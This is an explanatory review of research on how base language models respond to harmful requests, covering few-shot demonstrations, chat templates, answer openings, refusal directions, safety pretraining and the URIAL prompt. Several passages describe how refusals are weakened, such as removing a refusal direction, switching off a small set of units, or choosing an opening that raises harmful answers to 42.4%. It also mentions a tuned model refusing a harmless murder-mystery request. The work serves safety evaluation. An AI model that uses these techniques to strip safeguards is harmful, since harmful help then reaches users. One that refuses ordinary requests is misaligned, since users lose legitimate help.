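# Few-shot demonstrations and harmful-request compliance in base language models

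## Why does a base model need examples before it answers a request?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token is, given any stretch of text. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Next-token prediction remains the most common pretraining objective, according to *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026). A base model is one that has had only this training. The chatbots most people know are tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to act as assistants. Many are also safety-tuned, which means that developers have trained them to refuse harmful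 requests.

To find out what safety training changes, researchers want to compare how a base model and its tuned version answer the same harmful requests. But a base model often doesn't answer requests at all, whether harmful or harmless. Researchers usually address this by putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt before the request. The model then responds much as an assistant would, but the content of the examples also affects whether it refuses or complies.

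### A question as text to continue

A base model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's probability distribution for the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. This procedure doesn't distinguish a person's request from the reply to it. The model continues a question as it would any other opening passage, with the kind of text that tended to follow such passages in its training data.

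The text that follows a question is often not an answer. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, points out that a web page may list a question beside related questions without answering any of them, so a model trained on such pages may respond to a question with more questions. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave Gopher, a base model from DeepMind, the bare question "What am I thinking?" three times and got three very different continuations: a first-person story about lying awake, something like a blog post on films to see, and a string of further questions about where the writer was headed.

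OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the best-known example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, continued with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was in effect guessing a pattern, as if the request were "text on a random webpage". The continuation is a sensible guess for a web page, since the request looks like an item from a list of exercises.

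*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) sorts the behaviour of base models into four patterns. The moon-landing request can illustrate all four. GPT-3's actual output is an example of the second, and the outputs for the other three are invented.

- The model repeats the question, so that the output is the request to explain the moon landing, perhaps several times over.
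- It creates extra questions, as GPT-3 did.
- It adds context, for example a sentence saying that the exercise is for a first-grade class and that answers should mention the astronauts.
- It answers, but badly: a paragraph on orbital mechanics that no six-year-old could follow, or a good first sentence that drifts into another subject.

A base model that fails to answer a request may still be able to do the task. *The Turking Test* (2020) concluded otherwise. It asked an early language model to perform tasks such as returning a given word or character of a sentence, got senseless repetition in a large share of cases, and concluded that the model did not understand even trivial instructions. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues against that inference, because instruction-following is something developers add to a model, and a model that fails at a task under one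 wording will often do it consistently under another. Later evidence favours this view, since the same weights that produce a list of questions can produce a good answer when the text before the request changes.

Base models also differ in how often they fail to answer without examples, and some recent ones hardly ever fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each output as an answer, whatever its quality, or a continuation of the sentence. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, even with no formatting around the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a short template that introduced a user and an assistant. The template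 contained no examples, so this was still zero-shot prompting.

Qwen2.5's record probably reflects its pretraining data. The data for the mathematical versions included question-and-answer pairs from chat-model data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on text that joined each question directly to its answer. Examples even made these models less accurate. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the question alone and 23.8% with four worked examples before it. Whether a base model needs examples therefore depends on its training data, and a recent model labelled "base" may already have been trained on text that resembles an assistant's answers.

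### Training the model, or changing the prompt

One way to get reliable answers is to change the model's weights. OpenAI established the usual procedure in 2022, when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people wrote good answers to a set of requests, and OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compared several outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Training a model towards preferred answers is called preference optimization, and this version of it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Given the moon landing request, InstructGPT produced a plain account of people going to the moon, taking pictures and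 sending them back. The procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

The other way leaves the weights alone. In-context learning is a change in a model's output caused by examples in the prompt. Each example is a demonstration, a question together with its answer. (OpenAI uses the same word for the written answers in its training data, which is a different thing.) Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, write the arrangement as a single string. With k demonstrations, where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer, the model receives

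x₁ y₁ · x₂ y₂ · … · xₖ yₖ · x_test

and whatever it generates next counts as its answer to x_test.

Suppose the prompt now starts with a request to explain to a six-year-old why leaves fall in autumn, followed by two simple sentences about trees resting for the winter, and then the moon-landing request. The model is still predicting the next token, but with this demonstration the text looks like a series of exercises with their solutions instead of just a list of exercises. The likely continuation is therefore two simple sentences about astronauts rather than another exercise.

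*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example of how prompting differs from fine-tuning. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the same list, it does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, but it does give a higher probability to texts that look like the list. In the paper's notation, prompting with C gives P(X | C), the probability of a text X given C, while fine-tuning on C shifts P(X) itself.

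Researchers were using prompts to make base models hold conversations well before anyone described the practice as an alignment method. In December 2021, Rae and colleagues wrote a prompt that described Gopher's role and began a conversation with a fictional user. The model had previously rambled about the Golden Globes, but with this prompt it could discuss cell biology turn by turn. They also fine-tuned a copy of Gopher on dialogue data, and in 1,400 ratings people showed no preference between the prompted and fine-tuned versions. That same month, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported a longer prompt of 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words. Even the "plain" model in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) had one example conversation in its prompt.

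In August 2023 Han named the approach in-context alignment and measured it on open-ended requests. For each of 300 test requests, a search program picked similar questions from a pool of about 9,700 and put them, with answers written by GPT-3.5, in front of the request. GPT-4 then compared the output of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with that of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI tuned model. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons with no demonstrations and 78.4% with an average of 9.4. Randomly picked demonstrations raised its win rate to 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the examples resembling the request. This would be expected if the examples mainly established that answers follow questions, though a win rate cannot separate answering at all from answering well. URIAL, which Lin and colleagues published in December 2023, replaced the search with one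 fixed prompt.

A more recent account fits the same observations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the text is a dialogue in which it has to fill in the Assistant's part.

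### Responding, willingness and usefulness

A test with harmful requests can measure whether the model responds to the request at all, whether it is willing to help, and how useful the help would be to the person asking. Willingness here means only that the response goes along with the request instead of declining it. A tuned model nearly always responds to the request, so a simple count of refusals reveals a good deal about its willingness. The same count may reveal very little about a base model's willingness, because a base model may not respond to the request at all.

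| Output | Responds? | Willing? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question or unrelated text (a non-answer) | No | Unknown | No |
| Refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Vague or wrong attempt to help | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Accurate, detailed help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so usefulness has to be measured separately. When Rae and colleagues asked the prompted Gopher who had won the 2021 women's US Open, it immediately and confidently named Naomi Osaka, but the winner was Emma Raducanu. A reply to a harmful request can also be cooperative but useless. Wang and colleagues therefore object to scoring base models by a yes-or-no judgement of refusal or harmful content. They note that base models rarely refuse but follow instructions poorly, so their output may not help a malicious user. They instead use GPT-4 to rate how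 closely an output follows the request and, separately, how clear, accurate, well supported and detailed it is.

The non-answer causes the most trouble because scoring rules treat it differently. Many studies report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, so a repeated question counts as compliance. Other studies score what the model delivered. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes a response as non-compliant if it does not contain the requested output, and ignores a stated refusal if the model then complies anyway. This scheme works well on the recent models it was designed for, with two human coders agreeing on this label for all 100 responses in a validation set. But it would put a base model's repeated question in the same category as a refusal that gave no reason.

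The two rules can give very different results for the same outputs. Suppose a base model responds to 100 harmful requests with 60 non-answers, 10 refusals and 30 helpful answers. Counting every request it didn't refuse gives 90%, which makes the model look almost wholly compliant, while counting only the requests it helped with gives 30%, which makes it look fairly safe. Among the 40 requests it either refused or helped with, it helped with 75%, but this figure may also mislead because those 40 requests may not be typical.

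A non-answer is therefore poor evidence of either safety or willingness to comply. The same model may also fail to answer a question about the moon landing, and a different prompt may get it to help with the harmful request. Still, a model that has not complied has not shown that it is willing to. Running harmless requests in the same format is a useful check. If the model fails on those just as often, the harmfulness of a request probably had little to do with the failure.

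Demonstrations are meant to get rid of non-answers. Suppose they cut the number of non-answers from 60 to 2 out of 100 requests, and the model now refuses 24 and helps with 74. The share not refused is 76%, the share helped is 74%, and the share helped when non-answers are excluded is about 75.5%, so the choice of scoring rule barely affects the result.

Few-shot prompting measures the base model's own behaviour only if the demonstrations make it respond without also pushing it towards help or refusal, and early prompts gave reason to doubt that they would. Rae and colleagues' prompt for Gopher included an aversion to offensive language and the option of declining some questions. Askell and colleagues' example conversations contained no refusals of dangerous requests, but their models still often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because the polite and helpful character in the prompt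 carried over. They could not easily check this in live conversations by removing the prompt, because the model would then have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

Han found that the Llama 2 base models sometimes refused and sometimes complied when given one request, which was to insult the user with swearing. Of the five demonstrations most similar to the request, two contained refusals and three contained ordinary answers. Han guessed that this mix caused the models' inconsistency.

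## What does a base model do with a harmful request when it has no demonstrations?

Han's prompts gave the Llama 2 base models some refusals to imitate. But most of the base models that researchers have tested since 2024 refuse a fair share of harmful requests even when the prompt contains no examples, though the share depends heavily on the prompt. Before then, researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only when developers tune them, which would mean that a base model should almost never refuse.

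### Refusals without safety training

In September 2024, four interpretability researchers tested the assumption with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They gave the requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a tuned version of each. The tuned version of LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B, and the other two were the developers' own chat models. Each model always picked the most likely next token, so it had only one possible answer to each request. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and the researchers also read the outputs as a check.

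On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, which suggests that the harmful content caused most of the refusals, rather than a general failure to answer. The remaining 52% of the base models' responses to harmful requests include any non-answers as well as helpful answers.

The prompts contained no demonstrations, but the researchers put each request in a short template that labelled the user's words and the place for the assistant's reply. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its own chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so the researchers changed its template slightly. Vicuna normally also receives a system prompt, text placed before the conversation that describes an assistant giving helpful, detailed and polite answers. The researchers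 removed it when they tested LLaMA 1, to keep the base model from learning too much from the context.

In a follow-up test, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt added only labels for user and assistant. With Vicuna's system prompt in front, it refused 100%, although that prompt doesn't mention harm or refusal. The researchers called many of these refusals "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. They gave no matching figure for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been declining almost any request. They also warned against relying heavily on the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

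Later measurements differ on how often base models refuse harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two base models from 2024. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B refused 48% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35%. On HarmBench, another set, the order reversed, with Llama refusing 55% and Qwen 61%. The two tests also used somewhat different definitions of refusal. By contrast, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal from an OLMo base model on 60 harmful requests, while all four of its tuned versions refused nearly all of them.

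### Chatbot text in the training data

Readers of the 2024 experiment soon asked whether the models it tested were strictly base models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their web data could contain conversations in which a chatbot refuses requests. Developers may also add such conversations to the pretraining data themselves. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data written by earlier Qwen models, with instruction data mixed in. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes removing unsafe text from the pretraining data, which might leave a model with fewer examples of harmful help to imitate. The researchers accepted the objection and listed the lack of information about pretraining as a limitation.

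The problem extends well beyond those two models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the outputs of other language models. There is direct evidence for Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 documents from that data, each with a paragraph that opens with a phrase typical of chatbot refusals. The documents came from both pretraining and mid-training, a later stage in which the model still learns to predict text but from a more selective mixture.

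Among the original three models, LLaMA 1 is the best counterexample to the idea that base models refuse because their training data contains chatbot refusals. Its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT was released, and the other sources made up less than 10% of the data and probably contained few chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. One reader who had favoured the filtering explanation withdrew their comment after considering this result.

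Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with a minimal template and all of them with a fuller one, even though it cannot have learned to refuse from text containing the phrase "As an AI language model". Its training data, the Pile, predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the Pile for phrases that chatbots use about themselves and found no instances of this one in 383 billion tokens. The phrase occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later pretraining collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in a set of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning.

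People often write that they are sorry and can't help, usually because they don't know how. The researchers' best guess was that many base-model refusals imitate such text, which would fit the incompetent refusals particularly well. The model may also be predicting what the character in the text would do. An assistant asked to hurt someone may well decline, and a reader of the experiment suggested that a "henchman" would be less scrupulous. Some of Šekrst's results on a small OLMo 2 base model fit this idea, although they concern statements about consciousness rather than refusals. Of the cases where that model wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. A plain question produced such statements only 0.8% of the time.

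So chatbot text is not necessary for refusal. It may still matter in newer models, and there are signs that it shapes how they refuse. Gemma's and Qwen's base models often refused in much the same style as their chat versions, whereas LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals and Vicuna gave long explanations with moral advice.

The researchers found a similar contrast inside the models. They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Gemma and Qwen but barely changed LLaMA 1. They concluded that tuning strengthens an existing mechanism in the two newer models and changes the older one more drastically. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the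 request, so its age, its ability or the lack of chatbot text in its training data could each explain the difference.

Research from 2026 suggests that tuning does more than strengthen what is already in the base model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of a base model and its tuned version, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, which suggests that tuning built most of the final mechanism. However, Yu and colleagues found that refusals in base models depend on a small set of units, under 1% of the total. Switching these units off cut refusals on HarmBench from 55% to zero in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to under 1% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Switching off the same number of units at random also cut Qwen's rate, to 23%,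 so refusal in that model seems easy to disturb. The two findings are compatible if a base model has its own weak way of refusing and tuning adds a largely separate one.

### The opening of the answer

A base model that refuses about half of the time has not necessarily settled on refusing some requests and answering others. On many requests it could do either, and the first few tokens of its answer can decide which. If c is the opening that the model happens to generate for a request x, its overall chance of refusing is

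P(refusal | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(refusal | x, c)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. Suppose a model has two kinds of opening, one that leads to refusal 99% of the time and one that leads to it 10% of the time. If it uses each half of the time, it refuses 54.5% of requests. A change of template that raises the share of the first kind to nine in ten brings the refusal rate to about 90%, even though the model continues each opening exactly as before.

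To measure the second factor, Wang, Dravid and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B the 450 prompts of XSTest, 200 of them unsafe and 250 safe but similarly worded. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They placed each prompt between user and assistant labels, with no demonstrations, and had the model answer it eight times. In some conditions they fixed the opening of the answer by supplying its first few tokens. A judge model, WildGuard, then assessed separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

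| Start of the answer | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| Opening A | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Opening B | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

Openings A and B differ only in punctuation and spacing, and neither contains a refusal or any information about the request, but the share of harmful answers is 0.2% with one and 42.4% with the other. The apology produces even more refusals, but it makes the model decline almost all requests, including safe ones, while opening A makes it more selective.

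The likely reason is that the two openings resemble different kinds of document. Olmo's training data includes many reasoning traces, texts in which another model works through a problem before answering. After Opening A, Olmo's internal activity resembled its activity on those traces, and its answers ran to about 600 tokens. In the published example, it works through what the user is asking, describes the request as serious and illegal, and refuses. After Opening B, the resemblance to reasoning traces soon faded, and the answers ran to about 140 tokens.

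Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed that, for mathematics, such associations come from the training data. They replaced a common opening word with "chicken" throughout part of that data and retrained the model. Answers that started with "chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time before the change and 37.2% after it. The researchers did not run the equivalent experiment for refusal, so the evidence there is a correlation between internal activity and behaviour. The effect also varies by model. In two Qwen3 base models, Opening A lowered the refusal of unsafe requests instead of raising it.

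Base models can evidently continue a refusal, even if they don't often start one. In the 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. GPT-4 rated 68.6% and 85.4% of the answers harmful, respectively. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1% and about 16%, depending on the model and the wording. The rates for the safety-tuned versions were 0% and 2.1% without those added words.

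### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also put refusals into the pretraining data deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web texts for harmfulness and turned the worst into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They varied the speakers' names and occupations so that the model wouldn't tie refusal to one pair of labels. They rewrote other harmful texts to explain the dangers, and inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict it there. Most people would still call the result a base model, even though its training data includes many examples of assistants refusing.

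In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied whether it matters when a model starts training on this safety material. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One group received the safety material from the beginning. The others started on safe data only and received the safety material after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all.

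To test the models before any tuning, Sam, Goyal and colleagues used a method from Maini and colleagues in which the base model continues the beginning of a harmful prompt. A judge model then decides whether the continuation is harmful. The test suits base models because they have learned to continue text, and a failure to follow instructions can't be mistaken for caution. But it doesn't measure a refusal rate, since a continuation that moves to a harmless subject also counts as safe.

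Under ordinary sampling, the models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and those trained only on safe data were the least safe. When the researchers used the special tag to discard continuations that seemed to be heading towards harm, the models that had received the material from the start were the safest. Models that started later also saw less of the material, which makes timing hard to separate from quantity, although Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer.

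These models had the same design, size and number of training tokens, so their pretraining data alone made some safer than others before any tuning. The models trained only on safe data did badly. This bears on the dispute about Gemma because it makes filtering out harmful text, on its own, a less convincing explanation for a base model's caution, though the test did not count refusals.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a related method that adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On the same kind of completion test, the share of attacks on the base model that succeeded fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a variant of the method. A base model whose developer uses such methods may therefore be a poor stand-in for a model without safety training.

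### How much a zero-shot rate can establish

The rates are good evidence that a model can refuse before tuning and that it can at least roughly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The clearest case is Olmo-3-7B, which refused 56.3% of the unsafe XSTest requests and 5.5% of the safe ones when it generated its own opening. Both kinds of request use similar words, so it can't have been reacting to alarming vocabulary alone.

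A high refusal rate can also come from inability. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example from Hausa, a West African language. Before the study's fine-tuning, its model "refused" all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. A judge model rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality and 0.4% as high. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests, so it mostly couldn't write usable Hausa.

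Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't show how often a model gave harmful help, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful and others are counted as both. Yu and colleagues scored the same 159 HarmBench answers for refusal and for harm. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two rates add up to about 94%, so at least ten answers were neither. For Llama-3-8B, they add up to almost 104%, so at least six answers counted as both. In the Olmo experiment, the harmful label also covered answers that only repeated the request or began to comply, so 27.3% probably overstates how often the model gave real help.

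These figures are least reliable for comparing base models with tuned ones. The gap between a base model and its tuned version depends on the template, the opening and the scoring rule as well as on training, so the 2024 averages of 48% and 90% don't show that tuning alone added 42 percentage points of refusal. With one added description of a polite assistant, Pythia refused more often than the tuned models did on average, but that doesn't show it was safer.

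## How does URIAL turn a base model into an assistant?

Small changes to the text around a request can greatly change how often a base model refuses. URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment") is a fixed prompt. Lin and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, wrote it to make base models answer ordinary requests well and decline harmful ones. It made the base models of 2023 much safer than ordinary demonstrations did. But the prompt combines written rules, a particular style of answer and an example of a refusal, and only later experiments began to separate their effects.

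### The prompt, part by part

The prompt opens with the rules. They first introduce a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with each query under one heading and each answer under another. They then describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and call for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone. Of the two safety rules at the end, one forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content even where it might be helpful, and the other allows the assistant to decline controversial topics.

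Lin and colleagues adapted these rules from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to follow such instructions. A base model has had no such training, so the rules can only work as a description that makes some continuations more likely.

Three demonstrations follow the rules:

- A user asks how to hurt a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines.
- A user gives the assistant the role of a detective interrogating a suspect, and asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The assistant lists lawful techniques, such as building rapport and presenting evidence, and warns that intimidation is illegal.
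- A user asks for common types of renewable energy, and the assistant describes five.

The new request comes last, under its own query heading, followed by an empty answer heading. The prompt also encloses each answer in a pair of marks, so a program can cut off the output when the model produces the closing mark. Without this cut-off, a base model may well finish its answer and then write the next user's query.

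"Restyled" in the name refers to the answers. The two longer ones open with a friendly acknowledgement of the question, continue with a numbered list in which each item has a short title and an explanation, and close with a summary or a caution and an invitation to ask more. Lin and colleagues based this style on their analysis of which words tuning makes more likely and on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people tend to prefer to plainer ones. Given this prompt, a base model would probably answer the earlier moon-landing request with a cheerful greeting, a numbered list of what the astronauts did and an offer of further help, even though the user wanted only a few sentences.

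The refusal has much the same tone. The assistant sympathises with the user, states clearly that it can't help, suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft to the authorities, and ends by warning about the consequences of violence. This gives the model an example of a refusal that still offers the user useful advice.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. Because it never changes, a computer can process it once and reuse the stored result for every request.

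### Plain and retrieved demonstrations

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three simpler ways of prompting a base model. One was a zero-shot template, with the headings but no rules or demonstrations. Another used plain demonstrations without rules. In a plain demonstration, the answer to the question on renewable energy might just name solar, wind and a few other sources.

The third was retrieval, which Han had tried a few months earlier. Han's program turned every question in a pool of examples into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar lists. It did the same with the new request and picked the examples with the closest lists. It skipped any example longer than 500 tokens and stopped when the next one would have taken the total past 3,000. It put the most similar example last, right before the request. Lin and colleagues built a larger version with 800,000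 examples from two collections of training data for assistants.

Han points out that retrieval lets a developer look up which examples the model received with a given request, and so find bad examples or gaps in the pool. But retrieval takes more computation than a fixed prompt, because the computer has to process new demonstrations each time. It also makes the demonstrations for a harmful request depend on what is in the pool, whereas URIAL puts the same refusal in front of every request. The closest matches to a harmful request may have refusals as answers, or ordinary help, or a mixture, as with the request for insults that Han's models sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled.

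### Scores for answering and for safety

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 instructions from existing test sets. Of these, 800 were ordinary requests, on subjects from everyday life to coding, and 200 were harmful or adversarial. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety. A safety score of 1 meant the answer promoted harm or gave dangerous instructions, and a score of 5 meant it did not go along with the malicious intent at all.

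To check the judge models, people reviewed a sample of GPT-4's explanations for its scores and approved 94.1% of them. In a separate test, they compared pairs of answers and agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time. Since ChatGPT scored the safety answers, the check on GPT-4's explanations is weaker evidence for the safety scores than for the others.

These results are for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 base model, and its tuned version. The overall score is the average of all six aspects.

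| Model and prompt | Overall | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot template | 2.90 | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base, plain demonstrations | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base, retrieved demonstrations | 3.72 | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Tuned (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 4.47 | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Plain demonstrations made the answers a little more helpful and a little safer, but a safety score of 1.97 is still "moderately unsafe" on the judge's scale. Retrieved demonstrations brought helpfulness close to URIAL's level, so the model was clearly answering requests, yet its safety score rose only to 2.17. A base model can evidently behave like an assistant on ordinary requests without behaving like a safety-tuned one on harmful requests.

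URIAL's safety score was about twice that of retrieved demonstrations. Safety is only one of the six aspects, but it accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over them in the overall score. Without safety, the average is 4.03 for retrieved demonstrations, 4.34 for URIAL and 4.36 for the tuned model. Almost all of the remaining gap between URIAL and the tuned 7B model in this test was therefore in safety.

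A prompt can also raise a safety score by making the model refuse everything, which may be what happened to Pythia with Vicuna's system prompt. URIAL, however, raised helpfulness on the 800 ordinary requests from 3.05 to 4.22, which would be impossible if the model had started to decline most of them. In one published example, a user asks for a murder mystery twist. Llama-2-70B with URIAL suggests ten, while the tuned version declines because the subject might be harmful.

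However, the safety score is an average, not a compliance rate, so a score that looks "mostly safe" can include some seriously harmful answers. If 35 of the 200 answers (about one in six) had received the lowest score and the other 165 the highest, the average would be 4.30, almost exactly what URIAL achieved on Llama-2-7B.

### A single demonstration about renewable energy

URIAL differs from plain demonstrations in three ways that could affect safety: it adds rules, changes the style of the answers and includes a refusal. One of Lin and colleagues' experiments suggests that the refusal is not the most important of these, at least for a large model, even though it shows the model exactly what to do with a harmful request.

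Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with the zero-shot template and 4.96 with URIAL's rules and all three demonstrations. With the rules and only one demonstration, a question on renewable energy, it scored 4.88. The shortened prompt achieved about 98% of the full prompt's improvement without any example of a refusal or a harmful request.

Something else in the prompt must have made the model safer, whether the rules or the style. The rules explicitly forbid harmful content. But the style might be enough, because a model that writes in the voice of a polite, careful assistant may also respond to harmful requests as such an assistant would. Anthropic's 2021 example conversations and Vicuna's system prompt had apparently made models more cautious in this way, without demonstrating a refusal.

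The experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct, because it used the rules and the styled answer together. Distinguishing between them would require testing the rules and the demonstration separately and scoring both for safety.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran this kind of comparison but did not test safety. They gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, with and without the rules, and scored its answers on MT-Bench, a set of general questions each with a follow-up. The rules made no clear difference to the scores. Adding demonstrations improved answers to the first questions but worsened answers to the follow-ups.

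MT-Bench measures how well a model carries out ordinary instructions, so a rule against harmful content would have little effect on the score. The same rule could still have a large effect on how the model responds to requests for harmful help.

Zhao and colleagues also found that part of the prompt's apparent effect comes from URIAL's decoding settings, which always pick the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these settings, the base model scored 6.61 out of 10 on the first questions without any demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. Lin and colleagues used the same settings for every prompt on Llama-2-7B, so the settings don't explain the differences between those prompts. However, a base model tested with other settings may look much less capable of answering.

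### Testing the rules and the demonstrations separately

In June 2024, *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provided the missing comparison for safety. It broke a later version of URIAL's prompt into parts and tested them on Llama 2 base models of three sizes, using 100 ordinary and 100 safety requests from Lin and colleagues' collection. GPT-4o judged the responses. The safety scores were as follows.

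| Contents of the prompt, besides the request | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Headings | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Headings and rules | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Headings and demonstrations | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Headings, rules and demonstrations | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Adding headings to the bare request made all three models less safe but more helpful. The 7B model's helpfulness on ordinary requests rose from 1.61 to 2.68. Both changes probably occurred because the bare request often led to repetitive or meaningless text, and adding headings replaced some of it with real answers, including harmful ones.

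The rules greatly improved safety even without demonstrations. They raised the 70B model's safety score from 1.74 to 4.43, so they could account for most of the improvement that Lin and colleagues saw with a single demonstration on renewable energy. They worked less well on the 7B model, which reached only 3.19. They also did not make any of the models a good assistant. The 70B model scored only 2.66 for depth, against 4.33 with the full prompt.

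Demonstrations without rules did even better, but they included a refusal, so their effect combines the style with an example of declining. The demonstrations left little for the rules to improve. Adding the rules still raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.75 to 4.97, but it lowered helpfulness from 4.29 to 4.05. Huang and colleagues found this trade-off in the 7B and 13B models but not in the 70B model.

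So the rules do affect safety, and the MT-Bench finding doesn't carry over. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested a styled but harmless demonstration without the rules, which would show how much effect the style has by itself.

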